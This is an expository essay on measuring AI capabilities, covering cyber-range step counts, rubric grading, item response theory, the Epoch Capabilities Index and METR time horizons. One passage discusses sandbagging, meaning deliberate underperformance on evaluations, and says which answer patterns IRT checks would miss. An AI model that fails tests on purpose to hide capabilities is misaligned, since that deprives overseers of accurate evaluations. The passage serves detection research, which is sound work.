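AISI uses step counts to track models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack. Both had budgets of 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

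AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs in later testing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could be luck.

Step counts did give some warning of the first completion. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was getting halfway on average when the completion rate was still zero. If all 32 steps are equally hard, an average of 16 implies about 95% reliability per step and a 22% chance of finishing a run. Zero completions in ten runs would then have been slightly unlucky, with a probability of about 9%. A forecaster using this estimate would have expected the first full completion very soon, and it came about two months after Opus 4.6 was released.

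Extending the trend in average steps would have been less useful. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged only about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6. About four-fifths of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the three complete runs. A forecaster who waited for the average to approach 32 would have missed the first completions.

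Fast progress through the early steps can also be misleading. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled and finished about as far along as the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that the step counts don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a long operation. Starting new attempts at the step where the model stalled would help separate these explanations, because a model that passes the step from a fresh start probably has the skill.

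A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them. The newer version then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, so a tester who had read the earlier failure as a lack of industrial skill would have been misled.

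### Attacks with no planned route

The Last Ones has weaknesses deliberately planted for models to find, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing all 32 steps is only partial credit towards an attack on a well-defended company. AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

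*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports counts of 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The perfect scores may overstate how well the models would do against a similar network that was set up correctly, but the difference between none and all is far too large to be luck.

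GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero could mean that it nearly got in or that it never came close. Partial credit should distinguish these cases, but a range with no planned route has no single list of steps to count. If the designers chose one route afterwards and counted steps along it, they would give too little credit to a model that was making progress on another route, as happened with the milestone estimates.

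One remedy is to map several routes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* structures its scenarios with attack trees, diagrams that show what each step of an attack requires and how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a network has two separate ways in, and a model succeeds with the first 10% of the time and the second 20%. If it can try both, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in is 28%, but a tester who followed only the first route would estimate 10%.

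Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But the failures it describes seem to show that such tests overestimate the risk, since a model can do well on them without being able to combine its skills. Testers would underestimate the risk if they assumed that this weakness was permanent. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and proposes a way to score each operation as a whole.

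### Rubric points and unreliable graders

Rubrics can score work that doesn't follow a fixed route, but a high average score can hide a failure that makes the work useless. Suppose software has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently. It earns 95% of the points on average, but only 36% of its submissions meet every requirement. If it meets each requirement 80% of the time, about 1% do.

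METR's *Research Update* (2025) found a large gap of this kind on real software. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix issues in existing projects, and 38% (±19 percentage points) of its changes passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR then reviewed some of the changes by hand for several kinds of fault, accepting only those with no serious fault. None was ready to use as it stood. METR concluded that the agent often got the core function right. The automatic tests therefore measured a real ability, but they were poor evidence that the agent could finish the job. The model is old and the sample small, but newer models could have the same problem wherever automatic tests cover only part of the work.

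Grading by people or by another model can introduce errors. If a grader wrongly awards 10% of the points that a submission has not earned, a worthless submission scores about 10%. A small real improvement from zero is then hard to distinguish from grading errors, much as lucky guesses hide ability on a multiple-choice test. A model grader is especially risky on tasks that it could not do itself.

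Computer programs can grade more consistently. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, agents carry out analyses from published studies, and a program compares their results with the published ones. The partial score can show that an agent's results are getting closer to the published ones before any result matches completely. An agent that chose a different but valid method could get a low score because its output had a different format or scale, so each task specifies which analyses and methods to use.

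These instructions make the scores fairer, but the agent no longer has to decide what to investigate and how, which is part of what makes research difficult. A high score on *BixBench3* would show that an agent can carry out a study someone else has designed. Any mistakes in the original papers also carry over to the benchmark, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer.

Testers can reduce these problems by having experts review a sample of both high-scoring and low-scoring submissions. The experts can find failed work that scored high because the grading was generous or left out a requirement, and good work that scored low because the grader didn't recognise a valid method. Testers can also make essential requirements compulsory, so that points for setup and presentation can't compensate for a missing result. Someone still has to decide which requirements are essential, and this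 decision may be little better than a guess for a dangerous task that no model or tester has completed.

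## Does item response theory widen the range of measurement?

Partial credit gets more information from a single hard task, while item response theory places a collection of easy and hard tasks on one scale. A tester can then measure weak models with the easy tasks and strong models with the hard ones, and still compare them.

To fit an IRT model, an analyst starts with a table that has a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded results most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the discriminations. The analyst therefore has to fix two points on the scale by convention.

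Once the items have parameters, a new model's ability is the value of θ that solves

Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where xⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(θ) is the predicted chance of a pass. The left side adds up the model's passes, weighted by discrimination. The right side is what a model of ability θ would earn on average from the same items. Five passes on ten hard items imply a higher ability than five passes on ten easy ones, because a model has to be more able to earn them. But if two models take the same items, it makes no difference whether they passed the harder or the easier ones. Only the discriminations of the passed items count.

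### Joining two tests through the models that took both

Suppose four models take an easy test, a hard test or both. For simplicity, each test counts as one item with a slope of 1, and the easy test has difficulty 0. A model's ability minus a test's difficulty is then ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the model's score on that test.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
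| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| D | not taken | 73% | 5 |

On the easy test, B's ability is 2 and C's is 3. On the hard test, B's score of 12% places it 2 units below the test's difficulty, and C's 27% places it 1 unit below, so both results give a difficulty of 4. D scored 73%, which places it 1 unit above the difficulty, so its ability is 5. A and D never took the same test, but the analyst can now say they are 5 units apart, and predict that A would score about 2% on the hard test and D about 99% on the easy one.

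A second linking model is useful because the slope of the hard test is usually unknown. B and C differ by 1 unit on both tests, which confirms that the slopes match. With B alone, the analyst would have to assume that they match.

The accuracy of the link depends on the scores used to estimate it. If A were the only model to take both tests, and the hard test had 50 questions, A would pass none of them about 40% of the time. The hard test's estimated difficulty would be 3.9 if A passed one question, 3.2 if it passed two, and infinite if it passed none. D's estimated ability would shift by the same amount. Linking therefore extends a scale only if some models score above the floor on the harder test and below the ceiling on the easier one.

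Scores on two scales can be hard to compare when the scales share little data. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build an internal index from hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, but this index shares so little data with the public one that their scores are not directly comparable.

### Models that fail everything and items that nobody passes

If a model fails every item, the left side of the ability equation is zero, but the right side is above zero for any finite θ, so the standard estimate is minus infinity. Many programs avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption made before the test about how abilities are distributed. They then return a finite estimate, but the prior mostly determines it.

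Failing all 50 hard items from the start of the report (a = 1.5, b = 4) only rules out high abilities, so a model's estimated ability depends heavily on the prior. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives an estimate of −0.15. If the analyst expects new models to be stronger and centres the same curve on 3, the estimate is 1.43. A flat prior from −50 to 50 gives an average ability of about −24.5.

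Similarly, when every model fails an item, the item's estimated difficulty goes to infinity. Hofmann and colleagues note that their software in effect gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. If a new model is better than any in the calibration data, an adaptive test quickly gives it those items but can't rank them by difficulty. Other analysts delete such items, but if no model can yet do any of the dangerous tasks in a benchmark, that would mean deleting the whole benchmark.

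### Choosing items near a model's level

A fixed test has to trade range against precision, as *A benchmark is a sensor* notes. An adaptive test largely avoids this trade-off by giving each model different items.

In the earlier example, a fixed test with ten items at each of five difficulties measured ability with a standard error between 0.26 and 0.31. Suppose the tester instead has 50 items at each difficulty and gives each model only the 50 nearest its level. The standard error falls to about 0.19 at every difficulty from 0 to 4, matching the hard test at its most precise point. This requires a bank of 250 items, and the tester must use a few of each model's items to find its level.

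Hofmann and colleagues built such a test, called Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 language models. The test starts every language model on the same item and estimates its ability from the answer. It then gives the unused item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of items. They tried it on six other language models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 copies of each model saved during training.

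They judged the method in three ways. For validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and measured how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up all the movements in a training curve and compared the total with the net change. For saturation, they checked how consistently scores rose as training went on, with 1 meaning that they always rose. With 50 items per benchmark, the averages were:

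| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Chosen items, IRT ability | Whole benchmark, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (places off) | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Variance (lower is steadier) | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 23.8 |
| Saturation (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The middle columns show that most of the gain in validity comes from scoring by ability instead of accuracy, while most of the gain in steadiness comes from choosing the items. This helps to explain why Madaan and colleagues wrote in 2024 of a "false promise of item response theory". The methods they criticised used IRT with a fixed set of items, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that such methods can make training curves noisier. The variance measure divides by the net change, so a model that barely improves can inflate it, and the high figure for the whole benchmark may overstate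 the noise.

Near the ceiling, the method extended the range of measurement somewhat. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while its ability as estimated from 500 questions chosen by the method kept rising. The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in a chosen set of the same size, because questions with wrong answer keys usually have low discrimination and the method avoids such questions.

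The number of items a tester needs also varies. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once it reached a set precision, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. This variation could matter a lot for agent evaluations, where one run may cost as much as thousands of multiple-choice questions. But the study used ordinary academic benchmarks with plenty of easy items, and an adaptive test can't adjust its difficulty if it draws on 50 equally hard tasks.

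### Safety benchmarks and dangerous abilities

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 chat models. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, whether it avoids harm in health conversations, and whether it tells the truth.

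The Rasch model, a simpler IRT model, assumes that all items have the same discrimination. Statistical tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, and within each benchmark the discriminations varied about tenfold. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips brought almost no improvement, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept the two-parameter curve.

On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. They also ranked held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1–3% of the cost. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when a tester can run only a few items.

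These benchmarks measure how a model behaves, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how to make one. The study shows that IRT can shorten safety tests, but it does not test whether IRT can measure a dangerous capability. The models also were not stuck at the floor, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only 188 of the 5,255 items for lacking usable answers or giving the same result for every model.

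A model might score low because it fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IRT predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out even if its total score looks normal. In the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with extra caution under evaluation, either on every item or only on some. With the threshold set to flag 10% of honest models, this check caught at least 80% of the cases where models were cautious on some items, but only 35% of the models that were cautious on every item. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these consistently cautious models.

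The models in this experiment answered so as to look safer than they were, whereas a model hiding a dangerous skill would answer so as to look weaker. The same statistics should also detect clumsy attempts to do this. But they would miss a model that fails every item, or passes only the items a weaker model would pass, because its answers form no unusual pattern. Without an earlier estimate of the model's ability, testers could not tell deliberate failure from inability.

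### Using probabilities as well as passes

A tester can avoid the all-failures problem by recording a more detailed result than pass or fail. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) replaces the 0 or 1 for each item with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, where that probability is available. Models with only pass/fail results stay in the same analysis, and the same curve applies to both kinds of data.

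In the ability equation, xⱼ can then be 0.002 instead of 0, and the equation has a finite solution. On the 50 hard items, a model that gives the correct answers an average probability of 0.2% gets an estimated ability of about −0.1, and one that gives them 1.1% gets about 1. These estimates are close to the true values for the year-0 and year-1 models in the worked example, both of which would often score zero if only passes counted. Repeated attempts also help, since 2 passes in 1,000 tries give an xⱼ of 0.002.

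In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that adding models with probability data improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with pass-or-fail data. Adding many models with pass-or-fail data to a precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method weights every observation equally.

The method assumes that a model's average pass rate on an item equals the probability it assigns to the right answer. This assumption often fails, because a model can pass a multiple-choice question every time while assigning the right option a probability well below 100%. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one reporting probabilities and the other passes, and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two.

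Probabilities are also hardest to get for the models where they would be most useful, because many companies do not reveal them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for its final answer. Using probabilities also does not remove the floor at chance level on multiple-choice tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of these ideas in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It follows the method of Ho and colleagues, who treat a whole benchmark as one item:

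score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. They used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. They fitted the values by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, and set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

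The public index now uses a Bayesian version. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model's value is the average of a range of plausible values, published with a 90% interval. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The software cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so it enters a zero as 0.1%. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose values would come almost entirely from floors and ceilings.

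A benchmark's slope indicates how long it stays useful. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, leading models would take about two and a half years to make that gain on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

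Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the index, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the record had grown by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have been about 168. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index began, a 5-point gain meant that METR's time horizon roughly doubled, though the relationship may have changed since.

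An index value is easiest to interpret through scores on particular benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The index does not show whether a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

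The index widens the range over which analysts can compare models, so GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale. It is least reliable at the top of that range, where an early warning would have to come from. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat, lower part of the curve. A forecaster who took those difficulties at face value would expect models to master the benchmarks later than they actually will.

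### How soon an acceleration shows up

A developer may care less about a model's exact capability than about whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated capability growing steadily and then accelerating, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores, estimated the models' capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. The method flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

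When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

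The simulation was also an easier test than real data, because its models had a single underlying ability and its benchmarks got harder on schedule. On real data, the method identified the April 2024 acceleration, which Lewis suspects is partly an artefact. Growth was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set.

### A spike in one skill

A single overall score can rise smoothly while one dangerous skill improves sharply. Suppose an index has 40 benchmarks of equal weight, and a model improves by 28 points, or two years' progress, on a skill that only two of them measure. The index rises by about 1.4 points, which is five weeks' progress and well within the usual noise.

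A skill can even decline while the index rises. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to all six of their benchmarks, the estimate for a model called Amber rose during training while its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell. The joint fit hid the decline by giving weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend, so the researchers returned to a separate scale for each benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a similar result with safety tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

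The two-parameter curve implies that the abler of two models has the better chance on every item, so it cannot represent models with different strengths. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* by placing models and items on a map, where a model does better on the items nearest to it. They analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

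Not every departure from the curve is a hidden skill, however. On one navigation task, the map split the questions by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". Many models seem biased towards particular answers, which affects their totals. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of this bias, two models that had been 14 answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

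Epoch AI addresses the problem by building separate indices for specific domains. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the Cyber ECI adds 34. A large improvement in hacking skill alone would therefore have barely changed the general index.

The cyber index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests, put the April version of Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 had looked alike at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to their ceilings. Newer and harder benchmarks then showed the gap.

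This is a good result for the method, but the analysis appeared in June 2026, about two months after Anthropic gave the model to selected companies. It also covered only part of the danger, because most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so for that skill it had to rely on reports from companies and counts of newly disclosed flaws.

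Epoch AI rescales its domain indices to grow at the same overall pace as its general index. A separate index for each danger, if scaled this way, could show a sudden jump by one model or company, but not that hacking ability had been growing faster than general ability for years.

### What the scale owes to its benchmarks and models

The scale depends on which benchmarks analysts choose. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered any new questions. They also say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Analysts have to make smaller judgements too. For the cyber index, Epoch AI had to set a ceiling for one benchmark by estimating what share of its flaws could be exploited at all. It chose 65%, though any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

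The shortage of models that Lewis describes is harder to fix. The AI studies above that fitted individual items mostly had between 100 and 200 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that having so few can make the best items look more discriminating than they are. They randomly split their models in half, fitted the items separately in each half, and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that pulled back extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

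Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but does not add another test-taker. Models from one company may also share training data and methods, so ten of them can provide much less information than ten unrelated models.

The shortage is worst for a capability that has only just appeared. Suppose the newest model passes a dangerous task and every earlier model fails it. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step somewhere between the newest model and the next best, with an infinite estimated discrimination. The fit would look the same whether the next best model had a 10% chance of passing or none. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to run the older models many more times on that task or give them easier versions of it.

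## Is human working time a sound scale of difficulty?

Item response theory can't give a finite difficulty to a task that every model fails, but testers can still measure how long the task takes a skilled person. They can then place an eight-hour task on the same scale as ten-minute and one-hour tasks before any AI has solved it. METR's time horizon is based on this idea. The time horizon's value as a warning depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

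### Seconds and days on one axis

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, uses tasks that take humans from about one second to 30 hours, a range of roughly 100,000 to one. On a linear axis, every task under an hour would sit in the first thirtieth of the line. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same space, so the step from two seconds to four is as wide as the step from four hours to eight. The whole range contains about 17 doublings. At the paper's average rate of one doubling about every seven months, leading models would take almost ten years to cross it.

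A weak model can be measured only with tasks it can sometimes pass, so a logarithmic time scale does not by itself lower the floor. METR at first had only tasks of a minute or more, and the earliest model it could usefully measure was GPT-4. METR then wrote 66 tasks lasting seconds. GPT-3 passed none of the longer software tasks but 65% of the very short ones. With the time scale, researchers can say how far apart the two sets are without waiting for a model that scores between the floor and the ceiling on both.

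An earlier benchmark, Cybench, took its human times from hacking contests. Zhang, Perry and colleagues published it in 2024 with 40 tasks, each rated by its first-solve time, which is how long the quickest human team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the models of the day, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, so all their successes fell in the bottom quarter of the range, measured in doublings of time.

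A first-solve time is the fastest team's time rather than a typical one, so it tends to fall as more teams enter a contest. It may also include time the team spent on other tasks. METR instead paid people to work on one task at a time.

### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Besides the 66 short ones, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, there were 97 lasting from a minute to 30 hours and seven machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A one-minute task might involve looking up a fact on Wikipedia. An eight-hour task involves making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

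People with an average of about five years' relevant experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes rather than the arithmetic mean of 75. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR fits its passes and failures with the curve

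P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Because the difficulties are fixed in advance, METR can compute one model's horizon without looking at any other model's results. The slope also belongs to the model here, whereas in the usual version it belongs to the item.

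Suppose a model passes 80% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of 250-minute tasks. The odds are 4 to 1 at one length and 1 to 4 at the other, so the 50% point lies midway between them on the logarithmic scale, at √(10 × 250) = 50 minutes. Using natural logarithms, the slope is

β = 2 ln 4 / ln 25 ≈ 0.86

Each doubling of task length then divides the odds of success by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. The length at which a model succeeds with probability q is

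h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

which for q = 80% gives 50 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or ten minutes again. With real data there are many lengths, and software searches for the h and β that fit all the results best.

The table compares this model with a much weaker one that has the same slope and a horizon of two seconds.

| Human time of task | Horizon of 2 seconds | Horizon of 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 64% | 99.9% |
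| 10 seconds | 20% | 99.3% |
| 1 minute | 5% | 97% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | 13% |
| 30 hours | 0.008% | 4% |

The weaker model would have more than a 90% chance of passing none of 50 one-hour tasks, but it would pass about ten of 50 ten-second tasks, so a tester could see its successors improve.

In the real data, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The GPT-2 figure is rough because some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and METR entered zeros for the longer tasks, which required more text than GPT-2 could hold. But the trend does not depend on the GPT-2 figure. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 172 days, within the 95% interval, using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards.

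The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate. They are not a fully separate measurement, as METR acknowledged in January 2026, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it does no worse on short tasks.

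### Equally long tasks are not equally hard

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) considers whether agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they run the same risk of failure in every minute of human work. An agent's chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes, much as success falls with the number of steps in a chained task. Its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. The observed ratio is larger, at four to six, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ a good deal in difficulty.

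Tasks that take humans about the same time can differ in difficulty for an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore closer to solving half of the tasks of that length than to solving each one half of the time.

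Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because the method doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. On this view, the published figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but hard tasks lower the true horizon more than easy tasks raise it. Moss calculates that the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers every model's horizon together.

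Some of the spread comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They checked their longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, or an opponent who exploits weaknesses. After accounting for task length, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. A real attack on a defended network would presumably be messy too. However, progress was no slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

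One small METR experiment shows that a change that makes a task slower for people can make it easier for an AI model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. When METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer, the average time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report". o1 often searched for that name, found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. With the vaguer question, it searched more widely.

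### Whose working time?

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR timed maintainers and outside contractors on five real issues from one of its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times, so METR compares a horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

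Even for contractors, completion time depends on more than difficulty. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On longer tasks, the main problem is that METR averages only the successful attempts, and often more than half failed. The people who succeeded were probably faster than average, which makes those tasks look shorter than they are.

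In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The new analysis accounted for tasks with only a few timed attempts, tasks with guessed times, and failed attempts.

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The confidence intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider.
- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.
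- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A constant error in the human times does not affect the doubling time. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on the graph moves up without changing its slope. But an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data could not test. If the people timed on the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the one-hour tasks, an apparent rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would be four doublings, not three.

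Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with estimates of how long an engineer would need for each. Using those estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's tasks. They then timed contractors on four of the issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the estimates are too low mainly for easy issues, they make weak models look weaker than they were and progress look faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were much closer, at 39 and 51 minutes.

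This makes agreement between benchmarks less reassuring than a stable doubling time within one benchmark. The problem is greatest for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human working times for these tasks are more often guesses, which is one reason estimates for the strongest models have become unstable.

### Letting the scale bend

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given model by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from five hours to ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's public data, which by then covered 26 AI models and 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks.

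They compared their methods with a version that METR had itself examined in March 2026, in which all AI models share one slope:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

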